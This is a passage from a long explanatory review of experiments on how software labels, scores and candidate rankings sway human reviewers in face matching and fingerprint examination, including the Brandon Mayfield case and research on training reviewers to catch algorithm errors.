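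People rely on the label more when they can see less of the face. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Maryland test with 150 people, adding a drawn grey mask over the lower part of one face in some of the pairs. When unmasked pairs showed two different people, participants judged 16% of them to be the same person if the label was "different people" and 21% if it was "same person". With masks, the figures were 13% and 33%. The difference between the two labels in people's threshold for judging a pair to be the same person (the criterion) grew from 0.21 without masks to 0.45 with them.

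Masks made people rely more on the label and cut their accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but their average confidence stayed exactly the same. The same could happen to a reviewer working from a poor security camera still, where much of the face may be dark or hidden, although the experiment used only clear photographs with drawn-on masks.

In a second study with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some that the software was right 65% of the time and others 95%. It was right 50% of the time for both groups. With masked faces, the gap between the criteria was 0.16 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, compared with 0.45 for people in the earlier study who were given no figure. The researchers conclude that people rely less on the software when they know it makes errors. This is plausible, but they report a significant difference from the earlier group only for people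 told 65%, and the second study had no group that saw masked faces without being told an accuracy. The evidence is therefore weaker for the 95% figure, and most agencies would describe their software as at least that accurate.

The confidence scores that software displays can also change how similar two faces look to a reviewer. In 2025, researchers at Towson University showed 149 people candidate faces with randomly assigned scores. Even though the scores were random, they changed how similar the faces seemed. In the same study, 74% of participants named an innocent candidate, but it is unclear how many of these errors the scores caused. In the passport study by White and colleagues, people often picked a stranger from a list without seeing any score.

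### Overruling right answers

The labels in most of these experiments were wrong far more often than good software is. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) studied how people use answers that are nearly always right. In five online experiments, people in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. Control groups judged the second set without help.

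The answers came from a real algorithm, but it had made no mistakes on the 168 pairs, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few of them. In the first four experiments, they chose the pairs whose scores were closest to the algorithm's threshold, because those were the ones it would have been most likely to get wrong.

| Software's answers | Software's accuracy | People alone | People with the software |
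|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Decision and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Decision, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Decision, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Decision, wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Decision, wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Each row describes a group of 38 to 53 people. Every group did better with the software than without it, and the control groups did not improve, so practice cannot explain the gain. But every group did worse than the software would have done alone.

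In the first experiment, the software was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, and participants knew its exact accuracy. They still got only about 70 pairs right on average, so they must have overruled at least 12 of its 82 correct answers, or roughly 14% to 17% of them, depending on how many of the two errors they corrected. The software's correct answers helped most on the pairs that people found hardest when working alone.

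Participants also followed some of the software's errors. In the same experiment, a wrong answer from the software reduced accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points on true matches and 15 on pairs of different people. Those averages come from only four pairs of photographs, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

In Carragher and Hancock's last experiment, people were less likely to catch even an obvious error if they had seen the software's wrong answer. The experiment tested a common argument for human review, which is that people will catch mistakes anyone would notice, such as the reported cases Fysh and Bindemann mention of passport gates accepting men as women. The software made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock predicted that people would correct these errors, accept the remaining answers and so outperform the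 software, but the group as a whole was less accurate than the software. Wrong answers reduced accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones, so obvious errors are still more likely to be caught than subtle ones.

Two other groups worked with software that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. Their accuracy barely changed, from 73.9% to 73.6% in one group and from 76.0% to 75.0in the other, although the second group had heard only that the software would be right on "most" pairs. They didn't simply copy the software, since their accuracy would then have dropped to about 55%. Carragher and Hancock also take the result as a sign that people can roughly judge how good their software is. But software that is right about half the time sways people towards the right answer almost as often as towards the wrong one, and the two effects can cancel out. Howard and colleagues' volunteers kept much the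 same accuracy even while the labels were swaying them. Finding out whether people discounted the software would require comparing their answers on the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong.

### When a human check improves on the software

A reviewer improves on the software only by correcting more of its errors than she introduces. The accuracy of the two together is

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

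where a is the software's accuracy, o is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns, and c is the share of its errors that she corrects. (This c has nothing to do with the criterion.) The first term counts the right answers that survive the check, and the second counts the wrong answers that the check puts right.

Suppose the software is right 97.5% of the time, and the reviewer overturns 5% of its correct answers and corrects half of its errors. Together they are right 93.9% of the time (0.975 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.5). In 1,000 decisions, she corrects about 12 errors and introduces about 49. To match the software's accuracy, she would have to overturn no more than about 1.3% of its correct answers. Even if she corrected every error, that limit would rise only to about 2.6%, because the software makes so few errors.

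This allowance shrinks as the software becomes more accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors can overturn only one correct answer in 2,000 before adding more errors than they remove. People who misjudge a fifth of face pairs when working alone are unlikely to stay within that limit unless they accept nearly all of the software's answers, in which case they will also miss most of its errors.

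Human review can add more when the software is weaker. In the Kent experiments, three-quarters of the definite labels were right. The figures in the first table imply that, in the experiment where students checked the labels, they judged about 80% of the labelled true matches correctly, compared with 75% for the labels alone and 74% for the students on unresolved pairs. On labelled pairs of different people, they were right only about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the labels and 69% for the students on unresolved pairs. At an airport, students and software together would have correctly accepted more honest travellers than either alone, but also let more impostors through. The result for impostors is uncertain because each student saw only 15 pairs of different people.

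The Kent students also had an advantage over real reviewers. The researchers assigned the wrong labels without regard to how alike the faces were, whereas real software tends to make mistakes on faces that people also find hard. Carragher and Hancock found that people were less accurate on the pairs their algorithm came closest to getting wrong. The connection was fairly strong for true matches but weak for pairs of different people. To the extent that people and software make mistakes on the same faces, c will be lower in practice than a reviewer's general accuracy suggests.

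### Trust raises accuracy and hides errors

Whether people follow the software depends partly on how much they trust it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people in the United States on 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with help from software that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the software's help, again lower than the software's own accuracy.

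The published averages are enough to fill in the formula. The software made two errors in the 40 pairs, and participants corrected about 1.1 of them. They also overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers, or 7%. If they had corrected both errors but still overturned as many correct answers, their accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

Before the second half of the test, 130 participants said they trusted the software to help them and 30 said they did not. The typical gain was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. But the trusting group corrected fewer of the software's errors, an average of 1.06 out of two, compared with 1.33 for the others. Without the software's answer, both groups got about 1.55 out of two right on the same kinds of pair.

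Trust therefore seems to lower both o and c. Because the software was so accurate, people who trusted it gained more accuracy by overturning fewer correct answers than they lost by missing more errors, so they improved more overall. An agency that ranked its reviewers by overall accuracy could end up preferring those who are worse at their job of catching the software's mistakes. The finding about errors needs replication because Carragher and colleagues had not planned that analysis, each person saw only two errors, and the difference was barely significant. They also measured trust without trying to change it, so other differences between people who trust software and people who don't may explain the results.

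Some participants did better than the average suggests. Of the 160, 37 matched the software's 95% accuracy, 22 scored 97.5%, and 15 got every pair right. A reviewer's accuracy alone reveals little about whether they checked the software's answers. Of the 37 who scored 95%, eight accepted every answer the software gave, while another eight corrected both of its errors but overturned two of its correct answers.

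People who matched or beat the software had usually been better than the others at comparing faces without help, averaging 86% against 79%. Those who trusted the software more also tended to be more accurate when using it. Good reviewers may therefore need both a talent for comparing faces and a willingness to accept advice. But the test was short, with two errors in 40 pairs, and some of the 15 may have been lucky. Three people who had made no mistakes on their own made between one and three with the software's help. An agency that wanted to select staff this way would have to test them again, as the New South Wales researchers did with their super-recognisers.

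Participants seemed to expect to overrule correct answers. They knew the software was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and 79% of them predicted that they would do worse than the software. Their confidence in their ability to match faces was not significantly related to how well they did, with or without the software. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to overrule the software.

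### Rare mismatches and software that makes no mistakes

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed different people, far more than at a border. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test. Only 16 of its 160 pairs showed different people. The faces were all men's, with roughly the same ethnic mix as London. Participants saw the real answers of a research algorithm, which was right on every pair. The pairs were hard for people, who had averaged 64% in a trial run.

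The participants all lived in London. In the first two experiments, with 54 and 56 people, they judged each pair alone and then again with the software's answer. They knew about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. Anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 100%, but nobody did. People who saw only its decision became more willing to say "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. People who saw its similarity score were no more accurate overall.

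Mueller and colleagues show that people overrule software even when they know it is nearly perfect. The study could not show whether people would catch a rare error, because the software made none. When a is 1, the second term in the formula is zero, so a reviewer can only make the result worse or leave it unchanged.

If software makes one error in 1,000 decisions, most people who judge 160 pairs in a realistic experiment will never see an error. Researchers can make the software less accurate than it really is, as Carragher and Hancock did, but this may teach participants to distrust it more than they would at work. Researchers can also choose pairs that real software gets wrong. Edakoth and colleagues did this without showing participants the software's answers, so their study shows how hard the errors are to see but not how the answers affect people's judgments.

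### Why review can be worth a loss of accuracy

The formula counts all errors equally, although a false match that leads to an arrest is usually far more harmful than a missed lead. Suppose software reports 1,000 possible matches, 975 right and 25 wrong, and the reviewer again overturns 5% of the correct answers and corrects half of the errors. She rejects about 49 true matches and about 12 false ones. She makes the results less accurate overall, but the number of innocent people who come under suspicion falls from 25 to about 13.

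The exchange is worthwhile if one false match does more than about four times as much harm as one missed match. In general, the harm from a false match must be at least ao / [(1 − a)c] times the harm from a missed match. A police force could reasonably judge that arresting an innocent person does much more than four times the harm of missing a match, especially if an investigator can still find the offender in other ways. The balance could be different for a less serious action, such as asking a traveller to wait while an officer looks at a passport again.

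For a police search, the right value of a may also be far lower than the algorithm's advertised accuracy. Suppose the top candidate is right in only 2% of searches, close to the rate at which Police Scotland gets leads. Suppose also that a mediocre reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of the true matches and correctly rejects 80% of the wrong candidates (both figures are invented). That reviewer would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 2% for one who always accepted the top candidate. Review is therefore essential in such searches, even though the same person might make a passport gate less accurate.

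At a gate, reviewing rejected travellers is a very different job from watching for impostors the gate has admitted. Carragher and Hancock report that Frontex, the European border agency, requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose a gate performs exactly at those limits and, to use an invented figure, one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor. The gate would then reject about 500 genuine travellers for every impostor it stopped. The officer reviewing rejections will nearly always be right to let the traveller through, and may come to do so out of habit. Howard and colleagues also worry that staff will get used to explaining away the software's rejections. The officer watching for admitted impostors would encounter one in about ten million travellers.

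### From volunteers to trained staff

All these experiments tested students or members of the public. Carragher and Hancock acknowledge that people who take part for a small payment may not try as hard as staff whose decisions have consequences. Staff also learn about their software over months or years, while most participants used theirs for less than half an hour.

Many working reviewers are likely to have the same difficulty comparing faces as the volunteers, because reviewers did no better than untrained people in the studies by White, Weatherford and their colleagues. Facial examiners, who are better at the task and more cautious in their answers, might overturn fewer of the algorithm's right answers and correct more of its errors, but none of these experiments shows whether they do.

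The volunteers' reluctance to accept right answers may carry over less well to working reviewers. In the 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, trust in the software rose slightly with use, and 14 of the 30 people who had not trusted it said afterwards that it had helped. In Barragan and colleagues' second study, where the software was right only half the time, trust fell, even though nobody told participants which answers were wrong. Reviewers who work every day with accurate software will probably come to trust it more than these volunteers did. If so, they will overrule it less often and be more accurate overall, but miss more of its errors.

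Real false matches will be harder to spot than simulated ones. Barragan and colleagues' volunteers rejected most of the simulated false matches, but commercial software made no mistakes on those pairs. A reviewer who faces a real false match sees a closer lookalike, suggested by software that is usually right. Missed matches should be easier to correct because they often have a visible cause, such as a mask, an injury or a bad photograph.

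Real reviewers may also have to hurry, whereas volunteers in the experiments by Howard, Barragan, Carragher and their colleagues could take as long as they liked. Fysh and Bindemann note that a gate operator may have to watch up to seven gates at once. Carragher and colleagues cite research in which people compared faces less accurately under time pressure and towards the end of long sessions. Howard and colleagues expect that an officer with only seconds to decide will be less likely to catch a false match the software has accepted. This would fit their finding that labels most influence people who are undecided, since a hurried officer has less time to make up her own mind.

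## What do fingerprint examination and other forensic work show about relying on software?

Fingerprint examiners have worked from software's candidate lists for decades. They have long training, unlike the volunteers in the face experiments, and researchers have altered their lists while the examiners believed they were doing ordinary casework.

A latent mark is the print a finger leaves by accident on an object, and it is often partial or smudged. The examiner looks for places where a skin ridge ends or splits in two and marks some of them on the image. Software searches the stored prints for a similar arrangement, scores each one for similarity and returns the top 10 or 20 in order. The examiner then compares the mark with these candidates and calls each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* describes this comparison as the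 job of a trained examiner.

### Why a bigger database finds closer lookalikes

As with faces, searching a bigger fingerprint database turns up more innocent lookalikes. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in ten million has a print similar enough to a particular mark to fool an examiner. If detectives find an innocent suspect through witnesses or phone records, the chance that his print will fool the examiner is one in ten million. A search of 3,000 people has about one chance in 3,300 of turning up such a print. A search of 47 million people, the size of the FBI's database in 2004, should turn up four or five.

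In *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, Dror and Mnookin (2010) argue that examiners should require more similarity from a candidate found by a search than from a suspect found in other ways. A 2011 study of fingerprint searches reported that neither the profession's standards group nor dozens of laboratories seemed to give examiners any guidance on this.

Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified colleagues, recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. This fits the argument that searches make wrong identifications more likely, but he did not say how many correct identifications came from searches, so it does not show by how much.

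### Altering the lists of working examiners

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the order of candidates in a list affects how experts examine them. The 23 examiners were all qualified to give evidence in court. They worked remotely, through software that let the researchers add altered lists to the examiners' normal caseload without their knowledge.

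The researchers searched for 160 marks of medium or low quality among the prints of just over 3,000 people. Half of the lists had ten candidates and half had 20. Different examiners received different versions of the same list, with the true match near the top, near the bottom or missing. They had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. Together they made 55,200 comparisons, 1,832 of them with a true match. About half of the 3,680 lists therefore contained a match, although the researchers say most lists had none, as in real casework.

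Examiners spent significantly longer on a true match when it came first than when the same print came lower down. But its position did not significantly affect how often they missed it, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The claim that list order causes missed matches is broader than the result behind it, which concerns quick comparisons. Examiners made more mistakes when they compared prints quickly, and in those quick comparisons they missed the match more often if it was not first on the list. But they chose their own pace, so haste may not have caused the mistakes. They may instead have given up quickly on prints that were hard to compare.

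False matches were rare. The examiners reported 49, but 37 were on lists where they had reported more than one identification. Only one print on each list could be right, so these may have been clicking mistakes. The other 12 amount to about one list in 300. With or without those 37, false matches were concentrated in the first two positions on the list.

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), the full report on this experiment and two others, attributes the pattern to position, noting that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top while the true match was further down the same list. But the researchers had moved only the true match, so the wrong prints at the top were still the ones the software had found most similar. Examiners may have chosen them for that similarity, since a smudged mark can look more like a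 stranger's print than like a clean print of the same finger.

The second experiment is better evidence, because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that rank had nothing to do with likeness. The 31 false matches again tended to be near the top, and on ten-candidate lists they were more common when the list had been shuffled. But the researchers combined shuffled and unshuffled lists when they analyzed position, so likeness could still explain part of the pattern.

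The evidence on scores is harder to interpret. Widening the gaps between scores did not significantly change how often examiners missed a match. Shuffling the lists increased missed matches, but it also roughly halved the average score shown beside the true match, so either the rank or the score could have been responsible. In the third experiment, which altered both rank and score, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. The position of the true match had no significant effect on the time they spent or on how often they missed it, so the first experiment's clearest finding did not recur.

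Together, the experiments give fairly consistent evidence that false matches occur near the top of the list, but weak evidence that a low position causes missed matches. In real searches, most matches that examiners confirm are first on the list, so examiners have good reason to look hardest at the first candidate, and spending more time on it is not in itself automation bias. The danger is accepting less evidence for a candidate because it came first.

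### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and sent the FBI images of fingerprints, including one from the bag. The FBI wrongly matched that print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

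The FBI's part in the review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* begins with Terry Green, a supervisor in the fingerprint unit, who marked features on the image on 14 March and searched three databases the next day. The search of criminal records returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Police had taken his prints in 1985, when he was a teenager, after an arrest on a charge that was later dropped. Green saw only an identification number and the fact that the print came from a left index finger.

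Green asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green then declared a match and, following the laboratory's usual practice, did not compare the mark with the remaining candidates on that list.

FBI policy required a second examiner to verify the match. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners agreed without fully examining the prints himself. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly.

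The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons.

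Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone held so that they can testify. Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert appointed by the court, agreed with the FBI's identification. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released the next day. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

### What the search contributed

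The software worked as intended. It searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the ones most like the mark, and found one that was extraordinarily close. The Inspector General's office found in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* that as many as ten features of the mark broadly agreed with both men's prints in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The office knew of no earlier report of more than eight or nine features agreeing in this way in prints from different people.

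Some members of an expert panel convened by the FBI thought that faith in the search system had influenced the examiners. The Inspector General disagreed. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, and Green had already rejected the candidates from the other two databases. Green had also searched for matches to at least seven other marks from Madrid without declaring one.

These facts are strong evidence that Green did not simply follow the software's ranking. But an examiner can ignore the ranking and still misunderstand what a search does. Moses later explained that he moved towards agreeing with the FBI because he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight features. Such a coincidence is far more likely in a search of 47 million people than in the comparisons examiners made with individual suspects before such searches existed. Moses's experience may therefore have made the match seem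 more certain than it was.

### What the examiners and their checks contributed

Green let Mayfield's clear print change how he read the blurred mark. He had marked seven features before the search. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, and Daoud's print later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of those five. Green eventually listed 15 features shared by the mark and Mayfield's print, but five of those 15 did not exist on Daoud's finger.

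The examiners also relied on details such as pores and tiny dots, although the mark was probably too unclear to show them reliably. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, but they appeared in only one of several recorded prints of Mayfield's finger. The upper left part of the mark did not fit Mayfield at all. Green decided that it came from a separate touch, and Wieners accepted this. The laboratory's rules do not allow a match if an examiner cannot explain even one difference, so this doubtful explanation allowed the identification to stand. The Inspector General concluded that a more rigorous examination could have prevented the mistake, despite the unusual likeness.

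It is less clear whether the verification failed because Massey knew Green's answer. Massey refused to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. The Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the procedure, partly because Moses, who did not work for the laboratory, made the same mistake. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer before he reached his own, so his agreement does not show that knowing an earlier answer is harmless. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his view of the print.

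Wieners had led the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. First examiners may have been careful because they knew a colleague would check their work, or the second check may have caught very little. The review recommended that examiners record a mark's features before comparing it, and that the FBI adopt procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer.

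Mayfield's religion could not have influenced the original match, because the laboratory did not know about it at the time. The Inspector General believed that Mayfield's religion and legal work probably made examiners less willing to reconsider the match after the Spanish police objected. Contextual bias thus seems to have made the mistake harder to correct, though it did not cause it.

### Software for mixed DNA samples

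Dror and Mnookin distinguish three ways experts use technology, according to Dror and Wertheim. A machine may save time, as a calculator does. A person's skills and a machine may be used together, each doing something the other cannot. Or the machine may do most of the important work, as in a breath test for alcohol. Fingerprint searching fits the second description, because the examiner can check the software's suggestion by looking at the prints.

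Software that analyses mixed DNA samples is closer to the third. If several people have touched a knife, for example, the program estimates how much more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. An analyst usually decides how many people contributed and which signals are probably noise. Afterwards, she can check whether the result makes sense, rerun the program with different settings or decline to report it. But she cannot work out the answer by eye, so she may notice an absurd result but miss a wrong one that is plausible.

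Laboratories test these programs on samples from known contributors. These tests measure the software's accuracy but provide little evidence of whether an analyst would notice an error in casework. To measure reliance, researchers would have to give analysts some wrong results without warning, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Analysts' right to override the software is therefore weak evidence that they would do so when it is wrong.

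### Which findings apply to faces

Database size has the same effect on fingerprint and face searches, however well trained the person checking the candidates is. Green's mistake with the blurred mark could also happen with faces. An operator may be unsure whether a dark patch in a still from a shop camera is a scar or a shadow, then decide it is a scar after seeing one in a candidate's custody photograph. The Mayfield case cannot show how often this happens, but in the experiment with masked faces, labels had more influence when people could see less of the face. A second opinion from someone who knows the first person's conclusion is also a doubtful safeguard for faces, since volunteers followed labels from a person about as readily as labels from a computer.

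The fingerprint findings on list order are mixed and therefore less certain. Face searches also return ranked lists, so an operator may look harder at the first few of 50 candidates. The fingerprint results are a reason to test this with faces, but not a basis for estimating the size of the effect.

Error rates from fingerprint examination do not apply to face matching. Fingerprint examiners reported a false match on about one list in 300, excluding possible clicking mistakes, while Australian passport reviewers judged about half of their lists wrongly, counting missed matches too. The fingerprint lists came from a tiny collection, and examiners could answer "inconclusive". Finger ridges also keep their pattern for life, while a face's appearance changes with age, weight, expression and camera angle.

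Another important difference between fingerprint and face comparison is training. An untrained person shown two fingerprints would not know where to start, so nobody expects an ordinary police officer to confirm a fingerprint match. But everyone compares faces and immediately gets an impression of likeness, whether or not it is reliable. This makes it easier for agencies to assign face comparison to people with little training, and for those people to feel able to do it. The fingerprint evidence is therefore most relevant to facial examiners, who also have long training and a method. It doesn't directly measure how reviewers or investigators would behave, but there is little reason to expect them to resist a misleading candidate better than fingerprint experts do.

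Irrelevant information is also harder to keep from someone who compares faces. Green could compare Mayfield's fingerprint without knowing anything about him, but a facial reviewer sees a candidate's apparent age, sex and ethnicity in the photograph.

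## How can people be trained to catch an algorithm's errors?

A person who supervises facial recognition software has to compare two faces and also decide how much weight to give the software's answer. Courses in face comparison teach at most the first skill. The second involves knowing where the software tends to fail, continuing to check its answers even though they are nearly always right, and not rejecting a right answer without a good reason from the faces themselves.

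People who are good at comparing faces are not necessarily good at supervising an algorithm. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels swayed volunteers without changing how well they told faces apart, so improving that skill might not reduce the labels' influence. Three people in the 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues made no mistakes until they had the software's help. Knowledge of the software is not enough either. A reviewer may know exactly how often it errs and still accept a false match because the two faces look identical to her.

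No randomised trial seems to have tested whether training working police reviewers to supervise facial recognition helps them catch more of its errors. Searches of PubMed (an index of medical research) and a large preprint archive found none, though they could have missed one. The most relevant training experiments come from other kinds of work.

### Letting trainees see the software fail

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments in which engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Before accepting the diagnosis, students could check it against gauges and graphs, each opened with a mouse click. The aid could miss a fault or name the wrong one.

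In an early experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper showed some trainees wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training and only told the others that the aid might fail. According to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), the first group afterwards checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they checked the system no more than the others did while the aid was reporting no fault.

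Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid missed faults. For one group of students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters told these students how many faults they had detected themselves. The other group trained with an aid that worked perfectly, and heard only that it could fail. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

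| Failure during the test | Students who had met missed faults in training | Students who had only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 80% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 22% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

Training helped only with the kind of failure that the students had practised. Its advantage also disappeared after the first missed fault, apparently because the other group learned the same lesson from it. The percentages are rough because only 23 students took part and each saw only one wrong diagnosis.

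Facial recognition can also fail in two ways, by leaving the right person off the candidate list or by proposing the wrong one. If the Berlin result carries over, a course that mostly used missed matches as examples would make operators search harder for offenders without making them better at rejecting innocent candidates. Trainees would need to practise on both kinds of error.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how long the effect of seeing an aid fail lasts. They warned all 88 students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check its diagnoses. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all of them one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

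The early failure also changed how the students worked in between. Among those who worked with the aid for longer, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted for the whole two-hour session, although trust in the aid slowly recovered. The session was too short to show how often staff who do a job for years would need refresher training.

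Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A face reviewer could likewise enlarge both photographs without comparing them. A computer log showing that she enlarged them is therefore poor evidence that she compared them, so a test of supervision has to score her answers.

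*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. This is compatible with the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on. In those experiments, encountering a failure made students less likely to follow the automation when it next failed, but some still did.

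The spacecraft task also gave students better information than face reviewers get, which probably makes the Berlin results too optimistic for face matching. The gauges showed students everything they needed to expose a wrong diagnosis, and the alarm light stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. A reviewer who looks carefully at a close lookalike may find nothing that contradicts the match, and she gets no signal afterwards that she was wrong. Seeing the software fail can give her a reason to look harder, but that doesn't help if the photograph lacks the detail she needs.

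### Warnings and accuracy figures

Warning staff that software makes mistakes is much easier than building exercises around those mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such a warning with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether patients had a disease by judging the proportion of dark and light cells in 60 tissue samples, with advice from an AI system that repeatedly made the same type of error. They then judged another 25 samples without the AI.

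In the first experiment, with 175 people, some participants read that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those told how often it was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat the system's characteristic mistake when they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this copying.

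In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who worked with the AI system still made more errors than people who worked without it. The task was easy to do alone, so the system could do little to improve their answers and had many chances to mislead them. Software can usually help more in face matching, because good software is more accurate than most people. A warning that makes reviewers reject more false matches may also make them reject more true ones, so a test of the warning would have to count both.

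Face-matching experiments give little reason to rely on accuracy figures alone when training people. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants knew the true accuracy of the simulated software, yet they overruled some of its correct decisions, followed some of its errors and did worse than the software would have done alone. Mueller and colleagues found no link between people's trust in the software and their accuracy when using it. People's beliefs about its accuracy also had little to do with how well they performed.

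More specific information about the software's errors might be more useful to reviewers than a single overall error rate. In their evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues recommend teaching operators how the error rate changes with image quality, demographic group, length of candidate list and type of use. Reviewers would then know which results to doubt most. The recommendation is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested with reviewers.

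*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested people on a simulated task of avoiding collisions between ships, with advice from an imperfect automated aid. People performed better if they were told beforehand which features of the situation the aid used for its advice. Displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation gave no benefit. The explanation helped by making people follow the aid more often, but a reviewer facing a false match needs to overrule the software.

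For faces, it may be more useful to explain what the software leaves out. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. A mole that appears in one sharp photograph but not in another could reveal that the software has matched a lookalike. This check would be less helpful with a blurred still from a shop camera, where a mole may not show up.

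General training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* describes a test of doctors who had been trained in AI literacy and could accept, change or reject ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those who received only correct ones. The test included no untrained doctors, so it shows that trained doctors can still do worse when some of the advice is wrong, but not whether the training helped.

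### Feedback and planted errors

Feedback helps people learn to compare faces, but when mismatches are rare it can also teach them to expect a match. Weatherford and colleagues tried to avoid this in the second experiment of their 2021 study. After each answer, some participants saw the faces again and had to consider what made them similar or different. They still tended to miss rare mismatches. When fake IDs were rare, the door staff and bartenders who received this feedback did significantly worse than people outside the security trades, though the researchers want to see this last result repeated before drawing conclusions from it.

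The more serious difficulty on the job is that reviewers may never learn that they accepted a false match. Mixing cases with known answers into the real ones would give them this feedback. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether she missed it.

Airports offer a practical model, but success with luggage would not prove that the method works for faces. A screener who misses a gun can usually see it once the software points it out. A reviewer who accepts a lookalike may still see no useful difference between the two photographs, even after being told that they show different people. She would then learn only that the software can be wrong, although the Berlin experiments suggest that even this has some value.

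A police force could find suitable planted cases by running photographs of known people through its own software and keeping the pairs of different people that score above its threshold, as Edakoth and colleagues did for their test. A generic set of lookalikes would be less useful, because another supplier's software may confuse different pairs of people.

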